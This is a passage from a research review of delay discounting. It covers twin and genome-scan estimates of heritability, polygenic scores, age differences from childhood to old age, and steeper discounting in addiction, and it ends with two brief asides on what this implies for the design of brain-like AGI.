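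The studies also differ in their statistical models. Both of Anokhin's estimates in the pooled average come from models that leave out the shared environment and so attribute all the resemblance between twins to genes. Sparks and Cesarini included it and estimated its share at 12 per cent (confidence interval 0 to 54) and 7 per cent (0 to 26) respectively. The 38 per cent could therefore include a moderate effect of upbringing.

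### Patience or the value of money?

Kettlewell and colleagues also tested twins themselves, and their results raised a more basic doubt. Twice as much money may be worth less than twice as much to a person. Economists call this utility curvature, and one common formula for it is:

U = M^(1−r)

M is the amount of money, U its value to the person and r the degree of curvature. If r is zero, $20 is worth exactly twice as much as $10. Suppose someone is indifferent between $15 now and $20 in eight weeks. If r is zero, the delay has removed 25 per cent of the later reward's value. If r is 0.5, $20 is worth only about 15 per cent more than $15 even without a delay, so the delay has removed 13 per cent. A person whose utility curves strongly can therefore look impatient on a discounting test. If curvature is heritable, test scores will be too, even if genes have no effect on how much people care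 about the future.

To separate the two, the researchers gave 401 identical and 159 fraternal twin pairs time and risk tasks with real payments. In the time tasks, the twins chose between, for example, 15 Australian dollars now and a larger sum, from $15.50 to $24.50, in eight weeks. In the risk tasks, they chose between a guaranteed sum and an even chance of $30 or nothing. The researchers estimated each person's curvature from the risk tasks and used it to interpret the time choices. Their model described discounting with the quasi-hyperbolic β and δ, and allowed for people who treat a 50 per cent chance as if it were higher or lower.

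In the 2023 working paper, this model attributed none of the variance in β or δ to genes and 33 per cent to the shared environment. When the researchers left out curvature, the attribution shifted from the shared environment to genes. They suggested that earlier twin studies had measured the heritability of risk aversion, and concluded that time preferences were quite malleable.

Kettlewell and colleagues later revised the paper for the journal *Management Science* as *An Analysis of Heritability in Preferences Using Behavioral Models of Decision Making*. Its abstract reports a stronger genetic influence on preferences about risk and uncertainty than earlier work had found, but no longer mentions the finding about time. The online appendix gives new estimates for discounting, from the same number of twins:

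| Version and model | Genes | Shared environment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper: β and δ, curvature and weighting of probabilities | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Final version: number of earlier payments chosen, each list separately | 14 to 24% | 0% | 76 to 86% |
| Final version: β and δ, no curvature | 6% | 0% | 94% |
| Final version: β and δ, curvature only | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Final version: β and δ, curvature and weighting of probabilities | 25% | 3% | 73% |

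The last row reverses the working paper's result. The model for that row also uses choices where the odds are unknown, and assumes that curvature is the same whether or not people know the odds. With these changes, the genetic share rises from 0 to 25 per cent and the shared-environment share falls from 33 to 3 per cent.

The simple correlations in the appendix also count against the working paper's result. If the shared environment mattered and genes did not, fraternal twins would be as alike as identical twins. Across the four lists of time choices, identical twins correlated at .16 to .26 and fraternal twins at −.03 to 0. With 159 fraternal pairs, the margin of error is about ±.16, so the fraternal twins' true correlations could be somewhat higher, but they are unlikely to match the identical twins' on every list. The risk choices give little support to the idea that genes act through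 curvature. On the two lists with known odds, identical twins correlated at .07 and .05, less than the fraternal twins' .17 and .11.

The general point about curvature still holds, because every test that offers different sums of money mixes how people value those sums with how much they mind waiting. But in the final estimates, the genetic share in one group of twins can be anywhere from 0 to 25 per cent, depending on which model of choice is used. That is not enough to conclude that the shared environment is the main reason twins resemble each other.

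### The search for DNA variants

Genome scans avoid the assumptions about twins' environments by looking at DNA directly. About 99.9 per cent of the genome is the same in everyone (Graeber, Maneein and Schröder, 2026, *Genes, Cognitive Skills, and Preferences*). The most common kind of difference is the single-nucleotide polymorphism (SNP), a place where people differ in one letter of the DNA code. Everyone inherits one letter there from each parent and so has 0, 1 or 2 copies of the rarer version. For each SNP, a genome scan tests whether people with more copies have higher or lower scores. Since this amounts to about a million independent tests, researchers accept a result only if its p-value is below 0.05 divided by a million, or 5 × 10⁻⁸.

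Thorpe and colleagues applied this method to 134,935 US customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe, all of European ancestry, who had taken the MCQ. They tested 14 million SNPs against the logarithm of k and found 11 regions of the genome, or loci, that passed the threshold. Earlier scans had linked all but one of these regions to other traits. The strongest result was on chromosome 6, in a region also associated with risk-taking, smoking, intelligence and years of education.

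Some of the same researchers had earlier scanned the genomes of 23,217 people and found one variant linked to delay discounting, in a gene on the X chromosome called GPM6B. Its p-value was 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, just below the significance threshold. In the larger sample, which included people from the first, the p-value was only 0.053. Thorpe and colleagues think the original result may have been a false positive. The variant is rare, which makes its estimated effect more sensitive to a few unusual scores. However, mice without the gene differ in behaviour related to impulsivity.

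The combined effect of common variants is easier to estimate than the effect of any one of them. Neighbouring SNPs tend to be inherited together, so a SNP's association with a trait reflects its neighbours' effects as well as its own. If many variants affect the trait, SNPs with more of these neighbours should show stronger associations on average. The strength of this pattern gives an estimate of SNP heritability, the share of the differences between people that is associated with common variants. For delay discounting, the estimate was 9.85 per cent, with a standard error of 0.57.

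### Many variants of tiny effect

Those 11 loci account for very little of the 9.85 per cent. The p-value and sample size imply that the strongest variant explains about 0.045 per cent of the variance in ln k. A variant that only just passed the threshold would explain about 0.022 per cent. All 11 together therefore explain between about a quarter and a half of one per cent. If both versions of the strongest variant are equally common and ln k has a standard deviation of 2.05, one extra copy of the version that raises k increases it by about 6 per cent, which would shorten a half-value delay of 100 days to 94.

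The other 9 per cent or more must come from variants too weak to detect individually. If every variant were just strong enough to reach the threshold, about 450 would account for the full 9.85 per cent, and a scan of this size would detect roughly half of them. Thorpe and colleagues found 11, so most of the variants must be much weaker, and there are probably thousands. Geneticists call such a trait highly polygenic. Each person has a different mixture of variants that slightly raise or lower k, and the sum of many small independent effects tends towards a bell curve.

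A polygenic score adds up these effects for one person, multiplying each variant's effect, as estimated in a scan, by the number of copies the person carries. Rabinowitz, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic Propensity for Delay Discounting and Educational Attainment in Adults*, used Thorpe and colleagues' results to calculate scores for American children of about ten, who had made hypothetical choices between sums now and $100 after delays of up to five years. In 4,972 children of European ancestry, the score explained 0.3 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of k and 0.5 per cent of the variance in the area under the discounting curve, plotted against the logarithm of delay. The score did not significantly predict discounting in 1,769 children of African ancestry or 2,241 of mixed American ancestry. Scores from European samples usually work less well in these groups.

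Even the European result is fragile. Many children gave answers implying that a reward was worth more after a longer delay. When the researchers excluded everyone with any large reversal of this kind, 2,935 children remained and the association was no longer significant after correction for multiple testing. The smaller sample was not the only reason, because the estimated effect on the logarithm of k also fell by about a third. The score may partly predict which children answer carelessly or misunderstand the task.

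### Education and intelligence

This possibility makes it important to know how much the genetics of discounting and intelligence overlap. A genetic correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how much the same genetic variants are associated with two traits. Researchers can calculate it from genome scans of two different groups of people, so nobody needs to have taken both tests.

| Trait | Genetic correlation with steeper discounting | After removing cognition |
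|---|---|---|
| Years of education | −.57 | removed |
| Intelligence | −.39 | removed |
| Executive function (control of attention and action) | −.16 | removed |
| Starting to smoke | .32 | .12 |
| Acting without planning (questionnaire) | .48 | .24 |
| Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | .33 | not significant |

These figures come from Thorpe and colleagues. Squaring a genetic correlation gives the share of genetic variance that two traits have in common, which is about 15 per cent for discounting and intelligence and 32 per cent for discounting and education. The smaller scan had found much stronger correlations, −.63 with childhood IQ and −.93 with attending college. Better data have weakened the idea that discounting tests simply measure intelligence, but the overlap is still substantial.

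Thorpe and colleagues statistically removed the genetic variance that discounting shares with education, intelligence and executive function. No locus then passed the usual significance threshold, although 7 of the original 11 met a much looser one. Of 70 genetic correlations with other traits, 19 remained, including weaker ones with smoking and unplanned behaviour. The correlation with ADHD disappeared.

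The remaining correlations show that cognition does not fully explain the genetic links between discounting and other traits. The correlations that disappeared are harder to interpret, because a genetic correlation is compatible with two explanations. If patience helps people stay in school, removing everything genetic that goes with education also removes some of the genetics of patience, and so understates the links between patience and other traits. If people with more education are instead better at working out returns on money, the adjustment is appropriate.

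*Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting* (Fieder and Huber, 2026) shows how large the overlap with education can be. In 5,693 people from Wisconsin, most of whom left high school in 1957, a score based on the earlier, smaller scan explained about 4.5 per cent of the variance in years of education. That is about ten times as much as the newer score explained of the variance in children's discounting, and close to the 5 per cent explained by a score designed for education. Some scores in this dataset draw on scans of several related traits. If the discounting score is one of them, part of its predictive power may come from data on education. The dataset also has no measure of these people's discounting, so nobody can check how well the score predicts it in them.

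Graeber and colleagues started instead from a polygenic score for cognitive skills, in a German sample. The score explains roughly 11 per cent of the variance in cognitive tests. People with higher scores were more likely to own financial assets, by 3.4 percentage points for each standard deviation, but the score had no consistent relationship with how patient people said they were. This does not contradict the genetic correlation of −.39, because stated patience and choices between sums of money are nearly separate measures.

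### Why scans find less than twin studies

Estimates of how much genes contribute to variation in discounting differ widely: 38 per cent from twins, about 10 per cent from common variants taken together (the SNP heritability), and less than 1 per cent from polygenic scores or the 11 loci. The gap between the last two is mostly due to sample size. Individual variants have such small effects that even a sample of 134,935 people gives poor estimates of them, so scores built from those estimates predict badly. Larger scans should improve the scores, up to a ceiling near the SNP heritability.

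Rare variants are a better explanation than sample size for the gap between 10 and 38 per cent. Twins share rare variants as well as common ones, but a standard scan mostly misses the rare ones. Kettlewell and colleagues cite work on height and body mass index in which reading the whole genome closed most of the gap between scans and family studies. Nobody has yet done the same for discounting. Sample size does not explain the gap because the method for estimating SNP heritability does not need to identify individual variants, and a sample more than five times as large as the first scan's gave a slightly lower figure than its 12 per cent.

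The twin estimates may also be too high. Treating identical twins more alike than fraternal twins would inflate them, as would leaving out the shared environment. Effects that depend on particular combinations of genes would also inflate them, because identical twins share every combination and fraternal twins share few. The populations differ too, since most of the twin studies tested teenagers, while 23andMe's volunteers are older, better educated and better off than the average American. Measurement error lowers both kinds of estimate, so it cannot explain much of the gap. Correcting for a reliability of .83 would raise the 9.85 per cent only to about 12.

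Genome scans can also pick up environmental influences. Parents who carry variants linked to longer education pass some of them on, and also provide homes with more money and books. The effect of the home can then be mistaken for an effect of the child's DNA. Fieder and Huber could not rule this out because they had no DNA from the parents.

### Changeability and mechanisms

Discount rates could be highly heritable and still easy to change. An intervention that doubled everyone's half-value delay would leave every twin correlation in ln k, and therefore the heritability, unchanged. Discount rates could also be hard to change even if their heritability were low, because the rest of the variance includes measurement error and accidents of life that no parent or teacher controls. The working paper's conclusion that time preferences are malleable would therefore not have followed even if its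 estimate of 33 per cent for the shared environment had held up.

Heritability also depends on how much people's environments differ. If genes account for 38 per cent of the variance in a population and everything else for 62, halving the variance from everything else raises the heritability to 55 per cent, though the genes have the same effects as before.

Heritability also doesn't show how genes affect discounting. Variants that help someone do well at school may lead to a higher income, which may make it easier to wait for money. This whole chain would count as genetic in a heritability estimate, even if none of the variants affected how the brain values a later reward. Thorpe and colleagues found signs of other indirect links in the hospital records of 66,917 people. The team's polygenic score for discounting was associated with 212 diagnoses, but the associations with psychiatric diagnoses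 disappeared after adjusting for tobacco use disorder.

The genes near the variants give only weak clues to the mechanism. Thorpe and colleagues identified 93 candidate genes by several methods, and four of them appeared in every type of analysis. One encodes an enzyme that cultured cells can produce in response to dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. Another affects nerve cell growth. The researchers also used data on how DNA folds in different cell types to connect variants with genes. The results were spread almost evenly across dopamine neurons, cortical neurons, other neurons and supporting cells, so they don't single out the brain's reward system.

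Thousands of variants could all change the discount rate k by altering the strength of one signal in the brain, or they could act separately on memory, attention, arithmetic, schooling and the value of money. Both would produce a highly polygenic trait with the same heritability, so the designer of a brain-like AGI cannot infer from the number of variants how many settings control its patience.

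## Age comparisons from childhood to old age

Any change in a person's discounting with age shows how far their rate can move while their DNA stays the same. Most researchers study this by testing people of different ages at the same time. In these comparisons, discounting falls between childhood and the late teens, then changes little on average through adulthood.

### One form of curve

Green, Fry and Myerson (1994), in *Discounting of Delayed Rewards*, gave children, young adults and older adults imaginary choices between a sum now and a fixed sum later. The children discounted most steeply and the older adults least. A single form of curve accounted for more than 94 per cent of the variance in every group, with parameters that depended on age. They took this as a sign that people make such choices in much the same way throughout life. The curve is a hyperbola with an extra exponent, s:

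V = A / (1 + kD)^s

*Discounting of delayed rewards across the life span* reports that this curve also best described individuals' discounting at all ages. The discount rate fell with age and the shape of the curve also changed, and a separate parameter described each trend.

k is harder to compare between ages when the shape of the discount curve also changes. With the exponent s, a reward loses half its value after a delay of (2^(1/s) − 1)/k, which equals 1/k only when s is 1. If k is 0.01, this delay is 100 days when s is 1 and 300 days when s is 0.5, so it can differ threefold between two age groups with the same k. The area under the curve avoids this problem.

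### From childhood to the late teens

Larger studies confirm that discounting falls in adolescence. In *Age and educational track influence adolescent discounting of delayed rewards*, Lee, de Groot and colleagues (2013) asked 622 Dutch students aged 12 to 17 to choose between €50 later and a smaller sum immediately. Older students chose the €50 more often. This age difference depended on educational track, and in the lower track it appeared at all three delays (a week, a month and six months). In a study by Steinberg and colleagues, described in *Longitudinal Associations Among Socioeconomic Status, Delay Discounting, and Substance Use in Adolescence*, 10- to 13-year-olds discounted more steeply than people aged 16 to 30, with 14- and 15-year-olds in between.

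Klein, Collins and Luciana (2022), in *Developmental trajectories of delay discounting from childhood to young adulthood*, followed the same people over time. They tested 140 participants, aged 9 to 23 at the start, five times over about ten years. The best description of the change used the inverse of age:

score = a + b/age

Under this formula, the change between ages 9 and 12 is more than four times the change between 20 and 23, and nearly three-fifths of the change between 9 and 23 happens by 14. The paper's abstract says discounting "increased", but *Longitudinal Associations* reports the result as a decrease, which also fits Klein and colleagues' conclusion that the change reflects growing cognitive control.

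Follow-up studies differ on how much discounting changes after the mid-teens. The teenagers described earlier, who took a test at 16 or 18 and again two years later, became modestly more patient. *Longitudinal Associations* cites two other follow-ups that found stable discounting, one covering ages 15 to 20 and the other lasting six years and starting when participants were 13 to 15.

The order of the age groups can differ when participants actually have to wait. *Temporal reward discounting in children, adolescents, and emerging adults* (Scheres, Tontsch and colleagues, 2014) used a task with real waiting and real rewards. The 13- to 17-year-olds chose to wait more often than both the 6- to 12-year-olds and the 18- and 19-year-olds. There were only 28 adolescents, and they may have been keener to earn as much as possible. Still, the age trend in imaginary choices may not apply to every kind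 of waiting.

Reasoning ability and family income are also linked to discounting at these ages. DeRosa, Rosch and colleagues (2022), in *Developmental deviation in delay discounting as a transdiagnostic indicator of risk*, tested 1,843 children aged 5 to 18 with a task that measures the half-value delay directly. The task first offers a choice such as $5 now or $10 in three weeks, then lengthens or shortens the delay after each answer. Five answers place the child at one of 32 delays between an hour and 25 years. The relationship between age and discounting was curved, and children with weaker reasoning discounted more steeply. In a subgroup with low reasoning scores, children from poorer households discounted more steeply than children without a diagnosis, while those from high-income households did not. Most of the sample had a psychiatric or developmental diagnosis, so discounting may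 change differently with age in children generally.

### Testing eleven-year-olds

Young children's answers often make little sense as discounting. In the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, a long follow-up of American children, the children did an adjusting-amount task with a hypothetical $100 and seven delays from six hours to five years. The 9,848 children in *Household Adversity, Day to Day Experiences, and Birth/Pregnancy Complications* were just under 11 on average when they did the task.

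Gelino, Felton and colleagues (2025), in *Delay discounting violations vary by adolescent sociodemographics*, checked 11,307 participants' answers for consistency. Nearly half gave at least one inconsistent answer. Inconsistent answers were more common among children from low-income households, poorer neighbourhoods and racial minorities, and among those with weaker abstract reasoning. They were also concentrated in the delays presented first, so some children were probably still learning the task.

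Careless answers can bias an age comparison because they still produce a plausible discount rate. A child who answers at random will have indifference points that average $50 at every delay. The hyperbola that best fits seven points at $50 has a k of about 0.018, or a half-value delay of about 56 days. That is well below the 135 and 192 days of the typical adults described earlier. If more children than adults answer at random, children as a group will look less patient even if they value later rewards just as much as adults do.

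Excluding the inconsistent children creates a different bias, because it removes poor children more often than rich ones. The ABCD Study's *Neurocognition*, the guide to the data, gives conflicting advice. It recommends keeping most children whose value for the delayed reward rises by $20 or more from one delay to the next, and being cautious only when this happens more than once or twice. Later, it advises researchers to consider using only the children who pass every check.

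### Growing control or a weaker pull of immediate rewards

Psychologists have two main explanations for why discounting falls in adolescence. One is that cognitive control improves, so teenagers get better at keeping future goals in mind and resisting what is available now. The other is that immediate rewards become less tempting. Some models of brain development propose that the brain's reward system matures early and its control system slowly. If so, the two explanations predict different age patterns. Sensitivity to reward would be high relative to control in early adolescence, so discounting might peak in the teens if reward sensitivity drove it. If steadily improving control drove it, discounting would fall steadily.

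van den Bos, Rodriguez and colleagues (2015), in *Adolescent impatience decreases with increased frontostriatal connectivity*, tested both explanations in 50 people aged 8 to 25. Participants made choices that could pay real money, and the logarithm of k fell with age, with a correlation of .46 in size. The fall was fastest in early adolescence and there was no peak. Older participants were no more consistent in their choices than younger ones, so random answering is unlikely to explain this result.

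The participants also filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to time. Older participants reported thinking more about the future (a correlation of .42 with age), and people who did so discounted less. Enjoyment of the present did not change with age, but among people of the same age, those who lived more for present pleasure discounted somewhat more steeply (a correlation of .29). Teenagers may therefore become more patient for different reasons than those that make one 15-year-old more patient than another.

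Brain scans gave similar but weaker support to the control explanation. Discount rates were lower in people with stronger connections between the striatum, which helps to represent the value of rewards, and a right prefrontal area involved in control. But between ages 8 and 25, most of the connections the team measured strengthened with age and discounting fell, so the two would correlate even if neither affected the other.

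Klein and colleagues also favour control, because discounting levelled off in late adolescence and people with better working memory and verbal intelligence discounted less throughout the age range. *Undervaluing delayed rewards explains adolescents' impulsivity in inter-temporal choice*, a study of electrical brain responses, gives more weight to valuation. It measured how people valued single rewards when they had no choice to make, and this valuation partly accounted for adolescents' greater impatience. The paper concludes that both control and valuation may contribute. There is fairly good evidence that people think more about the future as they go through adolescence, but too little evidence to rule out changes in how the brain values rewards.

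### Average discounting in adulthood

There is much more pooled evidence for adults. *Temporal discounting across adulthood* (Seaman, Abiodun and colleagues, 2022) combined 37 studies with 104,737 participants. The correlation between age and discounting was −.068 (95 per cent confidence interval −.170 to .035), where a negative figure means that older people discount less. The result did not depend on whether rewards were real, how long the delays were or how researchers scored the choices.

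A second meta-analysis, *Aging and Economic Preferences*, used 125 estimates and found a correlation of −.04 between age and delay discounting, with an interval from −.07 to −.01. The correlation is distinguishable from zero, but an equivalence test showed that it was smaller than the limit set for effects too small to matter. The age difference was larger in online studies.

An average near zero could hide a U-shaped curve, with discounting falling until middle age and rising afterwards. Lu, Lu and Lu (2022), in *Differential Effects of Fundamental and Longitudinal Life History Trade-Offs on Delay Discounting*, predicted this shape from evolutionary theory, because an animal gains less from waiting when its body is failing. They found it in 242 Chinese adults aged 18 to 69, who each made seven choices. The curve was clearer when they replaced actual age with how old people felt physically,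 and older people in poor health discounted more steeply. *Delay of Gratification, Delay Discounting and their Associations with Age* describes a similar curve in 96 people from childhood to old age, but only the difference between the middle-aged and oldest groups was statistically significant. Seaman and colleagues found little support for such curves in the individual data from 12 studies.

### Does income hide an age difference?

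Neither meta-analysis took income into account. *Age-related differences in delay discounting* (2024), by Wan and co-workers, compared people aged 35 to 50 with people aged 65 to 80. The younger group discounted more steeply among people with household incomes below $50,000, but there was no age difference among those with incomes above $80,000. The results were the same with the MCQ and an adjusting-amount task.

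The researchers explain this with the "buffering hypothesis", which says that a shortage of money causes stress and makes people less patient, but affects older people less because they are emotionally steadier. People with high incomes do not have this stress at any age. In support of the hypothesis, the age difference among poorer people disappeared when the researchers adjusted for psychological distress.

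Their larger 2026 study, described earlier for its income results, supports only part of this account. Wan and colleagues found that patience rose with age among people over 35 (a correlation of .17), and the rise was significant in the low- and middle-income groups but not in the high-income group. That pattern alone does not show that the groups differ, and the direct test of whether the age effect differed with income was not significant (p = .072). The high-income group had only 94 people, but the middle-income group had only 99 and did show the effect.

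The data did not support the proposed role of stress. Distress fell with age, as the hypothesis requires, but it correlated at only −.05 with income and −.06 with patience, and adjusting for it did not remove the age difference. The education results also fit poorly, since the hypothesis would predict an age effect mainly among people with fewer resources, but the effect appeared only among college graduates, who tend to earn more. It is therefore still uncertain whether income changes the effect of age.

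### Losses and long delays

People discount future losses as well as future gains. A bill due in a year feels smaller than the same bill today, so a steep discounter may put off paying even if waiting makes the bill larger. Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2025) studied this in 594 adults aged 20 to 80 (*Age, income, and the discounting of delayed monetary losses*). Discounting of losses fell between ages 35 and 65 and then stayed about the same. The age difference was greatest for large losses, whereas in the 2026 study of gains it was greatest for the smallest reward, $150. These opposite patterns suggest that age does not simply lower one general discount rate.

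The age difference also depends on the length of the delay. In *The Effect of Delay Duration on Delay Discounting Across Adulthood*, Leverett, Garza and colleagues (2022) offered choices at 12 delays to 288 people aged 25 to 84. Older people discounted less than younger people at short and moderate delays, but about the same at five and ten years. Seaman and colleagues had found no effect of delay length, but they compared different studies rather than varying the delay within one.

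Life expectancy could produce this pattern. Suppose an older person has a 3 per cent chance of dying each year. The chance of living to receive a reward is about 99.7 per cent if it is a month away, but only 74 per cent if it is ten years away. An 80-year-old who turns down money due in ten years may therefore care about the future as much as a 30-year-old does.

For money at ordinary delays, neither the meta-analyses nor Wan's studies support socioemotional selectivity theory's prediction that discounting is steeper in old age. The theory bases this prediction on the idea that people focus more on the present as they have less time left to live.

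### Memory and mild cognitive impairment

Memory and executive function tend to decline in old age. If executive function keeps discounting low, as the control explanation of adolescence suggests, older people with weaker executive function should discount more steeply. Memory could also affect discounting, because people use some of the same brain regions to imagine the future as to recall the past.

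*Factors affecting temporal discounting in older adults* (Kable, Lempert and Wolk, 2019) compared these two possibilities in 100 people aged 58 to 93. Of these, 26 had amnestic mild cognitive impairment, which is memory loss greater than normal for their age but less severe than dementia. Participants made 51 choices between money now and more money within 180 days, and could receive real payments. They also made choices about risk, which let the researchers adjust for differences in how people value larger sums.

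People discounted less if they were better at recalling words, stories and drawings after a delay, or at naming animals and vegetables. Discounting was unrelated to performance on the two tests of executive function, which were joining numbers and letters in alternating order and listing words that begin with a given letter. The people with mild cognitive impairment discounted more steeply than the others. In choices about risk, people with better executive function came closer to choosing the option with the higher average payoff, while memory was unrelated to these choices. General mental sharpness alone would not explain why discounting and risky choice were related to different abilities.

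The results for memory and impairment overlap, because people with amnestic impairment have poor memory by definition. Memory differences within the normal range may matter less. This could help explain why average discounting does not rise in old age even though memory declines, but gains in income security or emotional stability could also offset any effect of this decline.

### Age, generation and survival

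All 37 studies that Seaman and colleagues pooled tested each person at one point in time, so they cannot separate the effects of age from those of year of birth. People aged 70 in 2026, for example, generally had different schooling from people aged 20, have experienced inflation differently, and have less practice with online tests. Income can also differ between the age groups for reasons unrelated to ageing.

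Differences in survival can make older groups more patient on average even if nobody's patience changes with age. Suppose that 60 per cent of the more patient half of a generation live to 80, but only 50 per cent of the less patient half do. If ln k has a standard deviation of 2.05, the typical k among the survivors will be about 14 per cent lower than it was in the whole generation. If patient people do live longer, even a modest survival advantage would account for part of the small age difference in the pooled data.

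Following the same people over time avoids mistaking differences between generations for effects of age. Klein and colleagues' participants also overlapped in age, so someone who joined at 9 and reached 19 during the study could be compared with someone who joined at 19. But in follow-up studies people may learn the task, impatient people may drop out, and a recession or a rise in prices can affect everyone between tests. Follow-ups also need to be long. If the pooled correlation reflected real ageing, k would fall by only about 2 per cent in two years, so the two-year retest studies of adults described earlier cannot establish whether k falls with age.

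### Age effects beside the spread within an age

The fall in discounting during adolescence is large enough to matter in practice. In van den Bos and colleagues' study, k ranged from 0.002 to 0.19, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1 in ln k. With a correlation of .46, the typical k at 20 would be a little over a third of the typical k at 10, though about one 10-year-old in eight would still be more patient than the average 20-year-old. The sample is small, and the margin of error runs from a 1.6-fold to a 4.2-fold difference between the two ages. If brain-like AGI develops in a similar way, its patience might depend on how far its learning has progressed as well as on its initial settings.

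In adulthood, the age difference is much smaller relative to the spread between people. The table converts the pooled correlations into half-value delays at age 70, assuming a half-value delay of 192 days for the typical 30-year-old and standard deviations of 15 years for age and 2.05 for ln k.

| Estimate | Correlation | Variance explained by age | Typical half-value delay at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
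| Seaman and colleagues, average | −.068 | 0.5% | 278 days |
| Seaman and colleagues, lower limit | −.170 | 2.9% | 486 days |
| Seaman and colleagues, upper limit | .035 | 0.1% | 159 days |
| *Aging and Economic Preferences*, average | −.04 | 0.2% | 239 days |

A correlation that explains less than 3 per cent of the variance can thus still correspond to a half-value delay two and a half times as long. But among people of the same age, half-value delays of 25 days and four years are each only about one standard deviation from the middle. Age groups also overlap considerably in Wan and colleagues' 2026 figures, which show a clearer age effect than the meta-analyses. If the patience scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 35 per cent of 40-year-olds are more patient than the average 70-year-old.

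## Patients compared with controls: addiction, ADHD and other diagnoses

Adults of different ages discount at much the same rate on average, but adults with certain psychiatric diagnoses discount more steeply than adults without them. Most of the evidence comes from case-control studies, in which researchers give the same discounting test to people with a disorder (the cases) and people without it (the controls), then compare the group averages. These studies need only a few dozen people and a single session, and they can cover disorders too rare for a general survey to include enough cases.

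Patients and controls differ in more than the diagnosis. People addicted to heroin, for example, tend to be poorer and less healthy than controls, and either difference could affect their choices about money. Patients also take the test after the disorder has begun, so the comparison can't show whether steep discounting came first.

### Addiction

MacKillop, Amlung and colleagues (2011), in *Delayed reward discounting and addictive behavior*, pooled 64 comparisons from 46 studies with 56,013 participants. Each study used choices about money to compare a group such as dependent smokers, heavy drinkers or problem gamblers with a control group. The addicted group discounted significantly more steeply in 48 of the 64 comparisons, and the control group did so in none.

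The average size of the difference depends on which studies are included. Over all 64 comparisons, Cohen's d was only .15 when each study was weighted by its precision alone, because a few huge surveys then outweigh everything else. In one of them, nearly 43,000 participants answered a single question about £75. The seven comparisons based on one to three questions averaged .13, while the other 57, which used the MCQ or a longer task, averaged .58. MacKillop and colleagues based their main results on those 57, which covered 3,329 people.

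They argue that very short tests understate the difference because they measure discounting crudely and people may answer them carelessly. Error does shrink a group difference, since the observed difference is roughly proportional to the square root of the test's reliability. But longer tests gave a d of .45 in people whose habits fell short of a clinical disorder, and a short test would need about a twelfth of a long test's reliability to shrink that to .13, so other causes probably contribute. Some surveys used loose criteria, such as drinking every day, which would include a person who has one glass of wine with dinner. Large surveys are also likely to be published whatever they find, whereas small laboratory studies that find no difference may not be.

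MacKillop and colleagues used a method called trim and fill to estimate the effect of such missing studies. If journals published all small studies, their results would scatter symmetrically around the average. Where small studies with weak results seem to be missing, the method adds imaginary ones to restore the symmetry and recalculates the average. The table gives the original and recalculated averages for the longer tests.

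| Group compared with controls | Comparisons | d | d after trim and fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulants, clinical | 6 | .87 | .78 |
| Gambling, clinical | 6 | .79 | .79 |
| Opiates, clinical | 3 | .76 | .57 |
| Tobacco, clinical | 11 | .57 | .43 |
| Several addictions mixed, clinical | 9 | .57 | .46 |
| Alcohol, clinical | 9 | .50 | .36 |
| All clinical groups | 45 | .61 | .46 |
| All non-clinical groups | 12 | .45 | .39 |

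The clinical total includes one cannabis study, whose effect (d = .20) could be due to chance. The differences between the types of addiction were not quite statistically significant (p = .07), so the order of the rows may not be reliable.

With a d of .61, patients and controls still overlap a great deal. If ln k follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the two curves share about three-quarters of their area. A random patient discounts more steeply than a random control about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance.

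The same d can still mean a large ratio between patients' and controls' typical discount rates. If the standard deviation of ln k is 1.3, about the value from the one-month tests described earlier, the typical patient's k is 2.2 times the typical control's. If it is 2.05, as in the study of foraging and risk, the ratio is 3.5. For a control half-value delay of 192 days, these ratios give patients a delay of 87 or 55 days. With the lower d of .46, the ratios are 1.8 and 2.6.

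### Newer estimates and the case of cannabis

In the 2011 analysis, some small studies counted several times. One, with 15 drinkers who had many symptoms and 14 who had few, contributed three comparisons, one for each reward size in the MCQ. *Substance related disorders are associated with impaired valuation of delayed gratification* (Kluwe-Schiavon, Viola and colleagues, 2020) used a model that allows results from the same study to be related. It included only adults with diagnosed substance use disorders and left out nicotine. Across 49 comparisons, the difference was .70 of a standard deviation, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from .19 to 1.22. This agrees with the earlier figure, but the interval is too wide to give much indication of whether .46 or .61 is closer to the truth.

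Differences were larger in samples that also had other psychiatric disorders, and in samples where drug use had started early. However, the measure of an early start was years of use divided by age, which also rises with length of use. The second result could therefore reflect starting age, length of use, or both.

Cannabis users did not differ significantly from controls. However, the discounting studies included only 135 of them, compared with 867 people with alcohol disorders, and the analysis found no firm differences between substances. Even so, *Differential Contribution of Drug Classes* (2026), a later review of impulsivity in users of different drugs, describes the effects for cannabis as the weakest and least consistent.

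*White matter signatures of addiction diverge across opioids, cannabis and nicotine* compares users of the three drugs on the same test. People dependent on opioids had an average ln k 1.06 higher than healthy controls, so their typical k was 2.9 times as high. The cannabis and nicotine groups did not differ significantly from the controls.

### Severity, gambling and gaming

Steep discounting goes with heavier use and more severe addiction, but too weakly for someone's k to predict much about either. In *Steep delay discounting and addictive behavior*, Amlung, Vedelago and colleagues (2017) pooled studies that correlated discounting with how much people smoked, drank, gambled or used drugs, or with how severe their problems were. The average correlation was .14, which amounts to 2 per cent of the variance. It was higher for severity than for the amount and frequency of use.

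A correlation this weak can be consistent with a d of .61, partly because case-control studies compare people from the two ends of a scale and leave out the middle. For gambling, *Delay Discounting in Established and Proposed Behavioral Addictions* (Weinsztok et al., 2021) reports a d of .82 across 28 case-control comparisons and a correlation of .22 across 25 studies that treated gambling as a matter of degree. Suppose that people with gambling disorder average 2 standard deviations above the population mean on a gambling scale, and healthy controls 0.3 below it. With a correlation of .22, the two groups would differ in discounting by about half a standard deviation. The difference between that and .82 could come from publication bias, from other differences between patients and controls, or from the restricted range of scores in the eight correlational studies that recruited only people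 with gambling problems.

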